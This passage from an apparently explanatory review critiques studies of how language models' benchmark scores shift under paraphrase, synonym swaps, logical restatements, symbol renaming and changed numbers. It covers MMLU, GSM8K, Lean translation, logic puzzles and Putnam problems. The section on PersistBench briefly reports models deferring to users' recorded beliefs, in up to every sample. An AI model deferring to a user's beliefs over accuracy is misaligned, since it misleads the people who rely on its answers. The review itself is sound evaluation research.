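|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the right answer, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the MMLU scores of 22 of the 23 models. The effect on AMEGA was less consistent, and only nine models had a statistically significant loss. Grammatical changes had mixed effects. Five models scored slightly higher on AMEGA after these changes, although none of the gains was significant. On SQuAD, the two smallest Gemma models gave fewer exactly correct answers after grammatical changes than after synonym swaps.

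Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure, but their own example from MMLU suggests another interpretation. The table shows parts of the example, with the words that connect the question to its answer in bold.

| Part of the item | Original | Synonyms | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the idea | "Abraham **Maslow** proposed the idea" | "Abraham **Maslow** proposed the concept" | "was proposed by Abraham **Maslow**" |
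| Content of the idea | "some motives are more imperative to survival than others" | "some motivations are more crucial to existence than others" | Same words, now at the start |
| Right option | "**Hierarchy of needs**" | "Ladder of necessities" | "**Hierarchy of needs**" |
| A wrong option | "Expectancy-value" | "Anticipation-benefit" | "Expectancy-value" |

Psychologists call Maslow's theory the hierarchy of needs, so a student who has learned the name can match it to "Maslow" at once. Changing "idea" to "concept" leaves that match intact, but changing "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities" breaks it, because no textbook uses that name. The right answer is still D, and a thoughtful student could work it out because a ladder suggests a ranking, but the question is now harder for people too. Llama had instructions to preserve such terms and failed to do so here, and the paper reports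 no human check of how often this happened.

SQuAD is a partial control, because there the rewriting model had to leave the answer unchanged. The gap between synonym and grammar changes was 6 points on MMLU but less than 1 on SQuAD, or about 1.5 if only exact matches count. The tasks differ in other ways, so protecting the answer may not explain the whole difference.

The MMLU losses are also suspiciously uniform. Eleven models from five companies scored above 76 percent on the original questions, and all of them lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. If the rewriting had spoiled a fixed share of the items, capable models would lose about that much whatever their design. Their losses could also be similar because they all depend on standard terms in the same way, and only a human check of the items could show which explanation is right. The paper also finds that larger models lose more on MMLU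 (a correlation of 0.84 with size). That may mean little, since two of the smallest models started near or below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their scores could hardly fall.

The two versions also change different amounts of text. Synonyms could replace words anywhere in an item, including the options, while the grammatical rules changed only main clauses that met their conditions. The synonym rewrites did more damage than the grammatical ones, but because of this difference, the study does not show that changing a word does more damage than changing a construction of the same size.

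### Reworded science questions and memorised tests

The ARC experiment in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* left the answer options unchanged, so renamed options cannot explain the accuracy losses. Two seven-billion-parameter models each answered questions that the other had reworded.

| Model answering | ARC set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
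| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Each row covers about 300 questions, so the net losses are roughly 18 to 30 questions. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but fewer than changed from right to wrong.

The paper raises the possibility that the models had memorised the test. ARC has been public since 2018, and a model's training text may well contain its questions and answers. A model that had memorised a question would do worse when it was reworded, but bad paraphrasing would also lower scores. The automatic checks tested only whether a rewrite was non-empty, different from the original and long enough, and manual inspection found some rewrites that added or omitted information. If these changes made about one question in 16 unanswerable, they could account for a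 loss of 0.06. The study did not search the models' training data for ARC questions. It also had no comparison set of questions written after training, on which a memorising model should lose little from rewording.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) made a weaker version of that comparison in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, and tested 34 models on them. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. On average, models gave more than one answer across the six versions of a question for 15 to 30 percent of questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

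If memorisation caused the losses, older benchmarks should show more of them. Lunardi and colleagues found a tendency in that direction, with a correlation of −0.33 between a benchmark's release date and the number of models that lost accuracy. With only six benchmarks, this could easily be chance. All six also appeared between 2017 and 2020, early enough that any of them could have been in the training data of most of these models.

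HellaSwag, one of the six, has a further problem. Its questions require the model being tested to choose how an unfinished passage continues, but the paraphrasing instructions told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. A rewrite that finishes the passage could change the question or give away the answer.

The same study includes an extreme case of models that answer consistently but poorly. Its six weakest models scored almost the same as one another on each benchmark, for example about 22 percent on ARC and 25 percent on HellaSwag. Models that always chose the same option number would get scores like these, and paraphrasing the questions would not change their answers.

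### Free-form questions and right answers in every version

Faghih and colleagues asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions that called for free-form answers, which can vary more than multiple-choice answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions, sometimes giving it a hint about structure ("change the sentence opener") or a tone such as formal or casual. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each remaining paraphrase was exactly the same request as the original, and a smaller model to check that each version implied the other.

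Five people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs, and the last column of the table shows how often they disagreed with the automatic filter. The average loss is accuracy on the original wording minus accuracy over all versions, averaged over the 13 models. SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions, and MATH-500 is a selection of competition problems.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, original wording | GPT-4.1, right in every version | Average loss, 13 models (points) | Human disagreement with the filter |
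|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 70.0% | 5.2 | 7.6% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 84.6% | 2.9 | 5.4% |
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 0.7 | 3.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 0.6 | 2.0% |

The losses are larger on benchmarks with a higher share of doubtful paraphrases. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, and most models answered so few SimpleQA questions correctly that their accuracy could not fall much there. Still, every model lost accuracy on GSM8K, where the paraphrases were least reliable, while five of the 13 gained accuracy on TruthfulQA, where they were most reliable.

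Doubtful paraphrases matter even more for the full-consistency rate, because one bad version can make a model fail the whole question. GSM8K questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6 percent of paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, about half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. The faults probably cluster on a few awkward questions, and many would leave the answer unchanged, but they could still explain a good part of GPT-4.1's fall from 94 to 70 percent.

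Faghih and colleagues tested this by requiring GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K paraphrases as well, which raised agreement with the human reviewers to about 97.7 percent. They then recalculated how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across versions.

| Model | Differing results, original filter | Differing results, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
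| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |

The paper treats these results as evidence that its conclusions do not depend on the filter. The results support this well for the weaker models, whose answers changed just as often with better paraphrases, but for the two GPT-4.1 models, between a third and a half of the apparent instability disappeared.

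The direction of the changes is also relevant to memorisation. When GSM8K questions were reworded, GPT-4.1's most common result was wrong on about 17 that it had originally answered correctly, and right on about 13 that it had originally got wrong. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation alone would produce the losses but not the gains. Some memorisation could still contribute alongside ordinary instability, and the general fall in GSM8K accuracy is consistent with this.

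Part of the change on SimpleQA was in how often the models answered at all. GPT-4o declined 55.8 percent of the original questions and 63.6 percent of the paraphrases, and GPT-3.5 went from 54.4 to 65.1 percent. The researchers also had each model paraphrase the question before answering, because they thought some wordings might elicit knowledge that others did not. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so most of the change came from declining less often.

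### Simpler sentences for the questions a model got wrong

If unfamiliar grammar causes errors, rewriting a question in familiar grammar should fix them. *Syntactic Blind Spots* tested this on five small models and four sets of arithmetic word problems. For every question a model got wrong, the researchers found a question with similar grammar that it had got right, and had a language model rewrite the failed question to match that question's grammar. On GSM8K, the Llama model then correctly answered 103 of the questions it had missed, which raised its score from 75.4 to 83.3 percent.

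The score could not fall, because the experiment never rewrote the questions the model had already answered correctly. It also lacked a control with ordinary paraphrases, but the results of Faghih and colleagues can serve as a rough one. The simplified versions fixed 32 percent of the Llama model's GSM8K errors and 28 percent of the Qwen model's. Faghih and colleagues' ordinary paraphrases fixed 32 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 22 percent of Qwen2.5 7B's, judged by the most common result. The model versions may not match exactly, but the figures are close enough to suggest that much of the benefit came from asking again in different words, regardless of grammar.

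The second line of evidence in *Syntactic Blind Spots* is that failed questions had more complex sentences, by this measure:

$$\text{complexity} = \frac{I}{D} + \frac{S}{n} + D$$

Here D is the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, and I is the number of such words between words that are grammatically linked. S is the largest number of grammatical expectations unmet at one time, such as a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, and n is the length of the question. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", D is 5 and the other two terms are fractions, so the score is mostly a count of content words. On GSM8K, the questions the Llama model got wrong averaged 28.1, and those it got right averaged 23.5. This may only mean that problems with more people, objects and quantities need more arithmetic.

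### Theorems that should translate the same way

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, asked models to translate theorems from English into Lean, then reworded the English and asked again. They wrote the paraphrases with fixed rules instead of a language model, so each edit changed one known thing. For example, separate rules changed "if … then" to "whenever", "Prove that" to "We show that", and "abelian group" to its synonym "commutative group". None of the rules changed formulas.

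Two correct translations can look quite different, so the researchers compared them using BEq+ rather than by their text. This program tries to prove each Lean statement from the other and counts the two as equivalent if both attempts succeed. A success is reliable, but a failure may only mean that the program did not find a proof. For example, it failed to prove that two correct ways of saying an equation has infinitely many solutions were equivalent. Any translation that Lean rejected also counted as different.

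The table covers miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and combines the results of four OpenAI models.

| Type of rewording | Pairs | Equivalent translations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept renaming | 20 | 5.0% | 0.0–15.0 |
| Definitions | 24 | 25.0% | 8.3–41.7 |
| Type or notation | 117 | 40.2% | 31.6–48.7 |
| Organisation | 98 | 44.9% | 34.7–55.1 |
| Conditionals | 184 | 45.7% | 38.6–52.7 |
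| Verbosity | 1,368 | 50.0% | 47.4–52.7 |
| Discourse phrases | 904 | 52.0% | 48.8–55.2 |
| Equivalence phrases | 14 | 57.1% | 28.6–78.6 |
| Quantifiers | 157 | 58.6% | 51.0–66.2 |

The 5 percent for concept renaming is one pair out of 20. A method better suited to such small counts gives an upper limit of about 24 percent, still below the intervals for all the types with more than 24 pairs. But the 20 pairs are spread over four models and may come from only a few theorems, which would make them fewer than 20 independent tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that renaming does harm because a model uses the English term to look up the matching name in Lean. On ProofNet#, their set of university-level theorems, rewording conditionals did the most damage, leaving only 25.1 percent of translations equivalent.

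The overall level of these figures is hard to trust. A pair counts as different if Lean rejects either translation, so the share of equivalent pairs cannot be larger than the share in which Lean accepted both. Yet the paper reports equivalence rates from 19 to 56 percent, while Lean accepted both translations in only 6.8 to 20.6 percent of pairs, depending on the model and benchmark. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same pairs under the same rule. The order of the types may stay the same once the figures are corrected, but that is uncertain too.

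On average, rewording did not make the models worse at writing valid Lean. On ProofNet#, Lean accepted 11.7 percent of GPT-5.4's translations before the rewording and 11.4 percent after it, and for o3 the share rose from 18.1 to 19.0 percent. Many of the failures were minor coding errors. For example, o1 interpreted a theorem about groups with 132 elements correctly both before and after "if" was changed to "implies", but after the change it wrote `SimpleGroup`, which does not exist in Lean's mathematical library, instead of the correct `IsSimpleGroup` it had used before.

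In another case, the paper counts a change as damage when it may have been an improvement. The theorem is that the whole numbers modulo n do not form a group under multiplication. Given the original wording, o3 wrote a Lean statement that no group structure exists on this set, which is false because addition modulo n provides one. When "Prove that" became "We show that", o3 wrote that some element has no multiplicative inverse, which is true and closer to what the theorem means. The first version matched the benchmark's reference answer, so the paper counted the second as the error.

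### Tasks where rewording changed little

Some failures persist when the question is reworded. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. They measured how often a model brought irrelevant notes into an answer and how often it deferred to beliefs recorded in the notes. To check whether particular phrasings triggered these failures, they paraphrased the queries in 50 of the samples.

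| Model | Failure | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Irrelevant notes | 36% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Irrelevant notes | 70% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Irrelevant notes | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Deference to beliefs | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Deference to beliefs | 52% | 52% |

Even the largest change here is a net difference of four samples out of 50. This is good evidence that these failures do not depend on exact phrasing, though changes in individual samples may have cancelled out. Also, a model that already fails every time cannot do worse when the question is reworded.

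This stability is unsurprising given the design of the task. The paraphrases changed the query but not the stored notes, which caused the trouble. In the full benchmark, only 10 of the 200 samples on irrelevant notes relied on an exact match between a query and a note, such as the same quoted sentence in both. Far more relied on a shared theme, which a paraphrase would keep. The tests also didn't require a chain of reasoning to a single correct answer, so they provide little evidence about word problems.

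A choice task gave a similar result. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presented situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat, and measured how often a model put the living subject first. The researchers used only paraphrases that two judges had accepted. Across 262 matched prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift. Libert and colleagues found that decisions shifted by up to 99 points between rewrites of a single dilemma. Their dilemmas had no agreed answer and their rewrites were complete, and either difference could explain the larger shifts.

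### Which rewordings are risky

Replacing an established name with an approximate synonym is the riskiest rewording, especially in the answer options. The large losses from synonyms on MMLU and the results from a small set of renamed concepts in Lean both suggest this, though neither study shows how much of the damage comes from names alone. A direct test would replace ordinary words in one version of each question and the same number of technical terms in another.

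Free paraphrases of word problems carry a moderate risk of causing wrong answers. They often change individual answers, particularly those of weaker models, but some of the lost accuracy comes from rewrites that alter the problem itself. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compared paraphrases that led a model to wrong answers with paraphrases that did not, and found that sentence length alone did not clearly separate the two groups.

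Rearranging a sentence while keeping its words usually does little harm on questions with a fixed answer, lowering scores by about 1.6 points on MMLU and 2.7 on SQuAD. Translation into Lean is an exception, since even replacing "if" with "whenever" often produced different code.

Sensitivity to names is also weak evidence that models rely on surface cues. The name "hierarchy of needs" determines the answer because it identifies Maslow's theory, whereas the word "left" in a word problem does not determine the answer. Knowing the name is part of what the question tests. A model that answers wrongly when the question says "ladder of necessities" may know the theory well but fail to recognise it under a name nobody uses.

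## Experiments that rename symbols, change numbers or restate the logic

Much of the doubt about paraphrase experiments is over whether the new wording still means the same thing. Formal logic removes a lot of that doubt because its rules preserve truth whatever the sentences are about. In one question, Gu and Chen told models that it was raining and that "if it is raining, then the ground is wet", and asked whether the ground was wet. The answer is yes. *Contraposition* swaps the halves of the "if" sentence and negates both, which gives "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The table shows that the two sentences are true or false together in every possible case.

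| Raining? | Ground wet? | If raining, then wet | If not wet, then not raining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | False |
| No | Yes | True | True |
| No | No | True | True |

Writing P for "it is raining", Q for "the ground is wet" and ¬ for "not", the rule is:

$$P \rightarrow Q \;\equiv\; \neg Q \rightarrow \neg P$$

*Double negation* is the rule that Q is equivalent to ¬¬Q. It turns the question into "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?", and the answer is still yes.

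Such a rewrite doesn't need reviewers to judge whether it kept the meaning, as the paraphrases did. But someone still has to turn the formulas into English, and everyday "if" does not always follow the rule. For example, "If you're hungry, there's cake in the fridge" does not mean that if there's no cake in the fridge, you aren't hungry.

Equivalent questions can also differ in difficulty. The original takes one step, from rain to wet ground. In the contraposed version, a solver has to suppose that the ground is dry, infer that it is not raining, notice the conflict with "It is raining" and reject the supposition. A model that fails only the second version may do so because of the extra steps rather than the wording.

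### Twenty rules applied to logic puzzles

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a metamorphic test from rules of this kind. They used three sets of puzzles that come both in English and as logical formulas. Each puzzle has premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. A rule changed the formulas, and a language model translated the result back into English. If the tested model answered the original and changed puzzles differently, the pair counted as a violation, so the violation rate is a flip rate.

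The 20 rules produced 76,298 pairs, and the researchers ran 3,091 of them on six models. One of the formula rules did not fit any of the puzzles.

| Level of the edit | Rules | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 3 | Add "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
| Symbol | 2 | "Social media application" becomes "property P" | 33.1% |
| Formula | 10 | "All A are B" becomes "everything is either not A or is B" | 24.8% |
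| Premise | 5 | Put the premises in another order | 16.3% |

Edits to the conclusion and to symbols caused the most violations in every model, and edits to the premises caused the fewest. Among individual rules, the violation rate was 37.5 percent for adding a false alternative to the conclusion and 34.0 percent for renaming properties and relations. It was 14.8 percent both for reordering the premises and for adding an irrelevant premise.

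Some of these violations probably happened by chance. Repeating a premise word for word changed 15.9 percent of answers, although it adds nothing to the puzzle. The researchers did not measure how often models changed their answers to an identical puzzle. Splitting a compound premise in two had the lowest rate among the rules tried on 200 pairs each, at 13.9 percent. If chance causes no more violations than that, it leaves at least 19 percentage points unexplained for the conclusion and symbol edits. A formula rule that removes always-true or always-false statements had a rate of only 6.7 percent, but the researchers could try it on just 15 pairs.

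Accuracy fell by less than the violation rates. GPT-5.2 went from right to wrong on 16.5 percent of pairs. On another 10.3 percent, its first answer was wrong and its second was either right or wrong in a different way. Its accuracy therefore fell by between 6.2 and 16.5 percentage points.

Asking DeepSeek Reasoner to reason step by step made it more accurate but less consistent. Accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 61.8 to 72.4 percent, while violations rose from 20.7 to 29.4 percent. Pairs with matching wrong answers fell from 29.4 to 13.9 percent, so the model now solved one version of some puzzles where it had previously got both wrong. Adding worked examples brought violations back down to 20.5 percent and raised accuracy to 81.8 percent. Worked examples did not reduce violations for every model, and DeepSeek Chat's rose slightly.

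The conclusion edits raise a separate problem when the premises contradict the original conclusion. Once "or five times five equals one" is added, judging the conclusion false requires knowing that five times five is not one, which the premises do not mention. A model that reasons only from the premises could reasonably answer "unknown". The published rates, which range from 23.5 percent for o4-mini to 53.0 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner, do not separate these cases from the rest.

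### The renamed puzzle that the model got right

Zhou, Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of renaming with a puzzle about a program that summarises text. The premises state that machine learning is supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning, and that the program was trained with machine learning. Other premises rule out unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The model correctly answered "true" to the conclusion that the program was trained with supervised learning, but answered "unknown" after the renaming. The researchers see this as a sign that it had relied on meaningful names.

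| | Original | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| One of the premises | The program was trained with machine learning algorithms | For every x, if the program bears relation Pre5 to x, then x has property Pre1 |
| Conclusion | Supervised learning trained the program | There is at least one x that has property Pre4 and to which the program bears relation Pre5 |

Here Pre5 stands for "was trained with", Pre1 for "is a machine learning algorithm" and Pre4 for "is supervised learning". The original premise implies that at least one algorithm trained the program, but the renamed one implies only that *if* anything trained it, that thing was a machine learning algorithm. All five renamed premises have this "for every x, if" form, so if nothing had trained the program, they would all be true and the conclusion would be false. "Unknown" is therefore the right answer, and the model gave the right reason,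 that the premises do not guarantee that such an x exists.

The puzzle's formula is at fault because it had already lost part of the English sentence's meaning. Renaming exposed the error by replacing the English with text built from the formula. The study's audit was not designed to catch this, since it compared each new text with the formula it was built from, and here the two agree. In that audit, GPT-5.4 checked 360 violations and flagged 54, and people confirmed that five were false alarms, or 1.4 percent of the 360.

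False alarms of this type should be more common for renaming than for reordering, which can leave the original sentences intact. The edit that renamed the puzzle also made its style stiff and mathematical. The 33 percent figure for symbol edits therefore probably overstates the harm done by renaming alone.

### Contraposition against the passive voice

Gu and Chen edited the questions with templates and checked them by hand. The table shows how often a model answered both the original and the edited question correctly. De Morgan's laws include the rule that "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B". A quantifier is a word such as "all" or "some".

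| Change | Questions | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | 290 | 72.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| Double negation | 350 | 84.6% | 93.1% | 98.0% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Rewritten quantifier | 60 | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 83.1% |
| Negated question, answer reversed | 350 | 94.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
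| Passive voice | 300 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| De Morgan's laws | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.4-mini failed about 80 of the 290 contrapositions but only four of the 300 passive versions. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes, not surface changes, cause the inconsistency. Results from the other models support this less: Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive voice than on contraposition, and o4-mini's scores on the two differed by about one point. Applying De Morgan's laws is also a logical change, but it caused almost no errors.

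The passive edits were very light. In the rain example, "Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground made wet?" This agrees with the small losses that Kostić and colleagues found when they changed grammar but kept the words. It doesn't test new vocabulary, which did more damage in their study. The contraposition row is not uniform either. It includes "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" as a version of "Is it true that cats are mammals?", but the original question has no "if" sentence to contrapose.

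Whether these results count against paraphrase as the most damaging class depends on whether that class includes contraposition. Contraposition rewords a sentence and keeps its meaning, so it fits a broad definition of paraphrase. Under that definition, paraphrase includes both changes that GPT-5.4-mini handles almost perfectly and changes that it fails more than a quarter of the time, so the class average depends mostly on which changes the experimenter includes. If restating the logic is a separate class, it harmed this model more than rewording did. Under either definition, the errors don't show that the model relies on surface cues, because contraposition adds steps to the reasoning.

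### Switching reasoning on

Two of the models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, have a setting that makes them reason at length before answering. Turning it on raised the share of questions for which GPT-5.4-mini answered all five versions correctly from 60.3 to 85.4 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 86.6 percent with or without it. Merely instructing the models to think step by step added only 1.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for GPT-5.4.

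Reasoning left GPT-5.4's overall full-consistency rate unchanged, but it had large effects in two categories. It raised the rate on nested negations from 50 to 94 percent and lowered the rate on questions about "all" and "some" from 92 to 20 percent. In the latter category, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and all of those answers were wrong according to the answer key. Without that category, reasoning raised the overall rate from 85.7 to 97.7 percent.

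Sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the collapse, because the model gave the same answer to 24 of the 50 original questions in the category. A long-standing disagreement about whether "all" implies existence might explain it. In everyday speech, "All of Maya's sisters play chess" implies that she has a sister, but in modern logic it does not, so "At least one of her sisters plays chess" does not follow. A model that carefully applies the modern rule would answer "Cannot be determined" where an answer key based on everyday usage has "Yes". The paper's example questions come from other categories, so this is a guess.

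### New names for variables in competition problems

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* tested renaming on much harder problems. Its dataset, PutnamGAP, contains all 1,051 problems set from 1938 to 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Each problem has four versions that rename the variables and one that changes the setting and answer but needs the same plan of proof. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with a minus sign for a gain. On the original problems, o3 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4 percent.

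| Version | What a radius `r` becomes | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | `radius` | −1.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Unrelated words | `monument` | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Misleading terms | `perimeterlength` | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Random letters | `qzxwvtnp` | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Rewritten problem | – | 12.9 | 14.9 | 10.0 |

Accuracy barely fell with descriptive names, and it fell more as the names became less helpful. This is what one would expect if models use names as clues, but the effect is small. Far more answers changed than the drops in accuracy suggest. With descriptive names, models failed 30 percent of the problems they had solved in the original form, but they also solved almost as many that they had failed. Much of this must be ordinary variation between attempts at hard problems. With misleading or random names, models failed about 36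 percent of the problems they had originally solved, so bad names account for perhaps six points of that. In a follow-up on four models, asking a failed renamed question again produced a right answer about a quarter of the time.

Some of the "renamed" questions are identical to the originals. For example, one problem asks for the shape of a buoy that has the greatest volume for its surface area, and its four renamed versions are unchanged because its letters occur only in the official solution. Problems like this dilute the average, so renaming may lower scores more than the table shows on questions that do contain symbols. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model tested on a small sample, lost 11.8 points when random letters replaced the variables. In a pilot on 100 of the garbled problems, o3's score rose from 48 to 58 percent when it was told to translate the symbols back into clear ones, though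 chance could explain a gain of that size.

The drops are much smaller than the violation rates for renaming in *LGMT*, partly because the drops measure lost accuracy and the violation rates count changed answers. Replacing a variable called `r` also removes little meaning, far less than replacing "supervised learning", or "hierarchy of needs" in the synonym experiments. Renaming seems to do the most damage when it removes a term that the model learned about in training.

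### When the rewritten problem is harder, or false

The paper's main conclusion, drawn from the rewritten problems, is that models' chief weakness is carrying a proof plan into a new setting. But many of the rewrites are harder than the originals. For example, the original buoy has a cone at each end, and the best ratio of height to radius is (2/5)√5. The rewritten buoy has a single, shorter cone. The steps are the same, but the best ratio is now the solution of a cubic equation, about 1.552, so the algebra is messier.

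The researchers had another model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any results. It rated 487 of the rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537 problems, rewriting lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points instead of 10, and the most harmful kind of renaming lowered them by 2.0. Most of the apparent gap between renaming and rewriting therefore came from problems that had become harder.

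At least one rewrite is impossible. The original problem concerns three infinite sums, u, v and w, and asks for a proof that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw = 1. The rewrite changes the first term of u from 1 to 2 and asks for a proof that the result is always 8:

$$U = 2 + \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^6}{6!} + \cdots, \quad V = x + \frac{x^4}{4!} + \cdots, \quad W = \frac{x^2}{2!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} + \cdots$$

At x = 0 the expression equals 8, but at x = 1 it is about 8.008, so no valid proof exists. The paper presents o3's failure as a case of losing the plan. In another of its four case studies, the rewritten problem is to find the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve. The model gave the straight-line distance, which is the usual meaning of "segment", but the answer key used the distance along the curve.

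All five model judges had to approve each rewrite twice in a row, and a manual check of a tenth of the rewrites found no substantive errors, but these two problems still passed. The renamed versions do not have this risk, because swapping one symbol for another cannot make a true statement false.

### New numbers can need new steps

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made number changes a well-known test. They turned GSM8K questions into templates that could generate many versions. Their evidence is now mainly of historical interest. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the paper as a case study in why such comparisons need proper statistics. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested recent models on 1,000 of the questions and found the benchmark saturated. The remaining errors followed ambiguous additions, where the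 reader cannot tell whether a new detail should affect the answer. "Two of the pencils were broken" would be an example in Maya's problem.

*Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops. The researchers tested models on 6,701 questions made by changing the numbers in 1,121 GSM8K questions. Accuracy fell from 99.0 to 81.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 97.0 to 73.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The researchers estimate that about 8 percent of the new answer keys are wrong, so even a perfect model would appear to lose about 8 points. They report that removing the faulty items changed the drops only modestly.

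Rounding accounts for another part of the drop in scores. If Maya packs 36 pencils into boxes of 12, she needs 3 boxes. With 40 pencils, division gives 3.33, which must be rounded up to 4, so changing one number adds a step. In tests where models wrote a short program for each question, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues tried rounding the results automatically. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the new versions from 69.2 to 76.0 percent, compared with 83.6 percent on the originals.

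Rewording a problem doesn't change its arithmetic, so an error after rewording suggests that the model misread or misinterpreted the text. An error after a number change may come from arithmetic, rounding or a memorised answer that no longer applies. Number changes help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised "29" as the answer to the pencil problem will be wrong if the problem is changed so that Maya buys four boxes.

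In competition mathematics, changing the numbers can make the best method unusable. For example, 3,599 is 60² − 1, so it factors immediately into 59 × 61, but that shortcut does not work for 3,601. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to problems in which one procedure works for any numbers.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The clearest number-change experiment uses a problem with almost no arithmetic. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models that a girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers used four pairs of numbers, none above seven, so the method and difficulty stayed the same.

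GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, over 60 attempts at each. Its average accuracy of 48 percent does not show this difference. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the only models with higher averages, also varied widely between pairs. With so many attempts, random variation in the answers cannot explain the pattern.

Three control questions kept the opening sentence but asked something else, such as how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. Models that had failed the original question did well on the controls, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, add one and recognise Alice as a girl. But they could not reliably count her among her brother's sisters, and their success depended on the numbers in the question, which should not have affected it.

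To test models that reason at length, the researchers changed the problem from one about siblings to one about friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8 percent, and its accuracy varied widely with the numbers used, although it scored 97.3 percent on MATH-500. The accuracy of the stronger o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly.

The experiment also showed apparent memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the original problem became public and solved it almost perfectly, even with Bob in place of Alice, but its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished version that featured both Alice and Bob. The researchers deliberately reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem.

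These swings are far larger than any average loss from paraphrase, and they involved no rewording. But the researchers built their tests around a problem that many models were already known to get wrong, while a benchmark average includes many questions on which nothing goes wrong. They also used only a few templates, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment shows that irrelevant numbers could determine whether those models answered correctly, but not how often this happens across ordinary questions.

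## Experiments that change a database schema or a tool definition

Renaming a variable in a competition problem lowers accuracy only slightly, partly because the problem still states what the variable stands for. A database column's name is often the only indication of what the column holds, so renaming it can remove information the model needs. This makes a failure after a schema change harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked information rather than reasoned wrongly.

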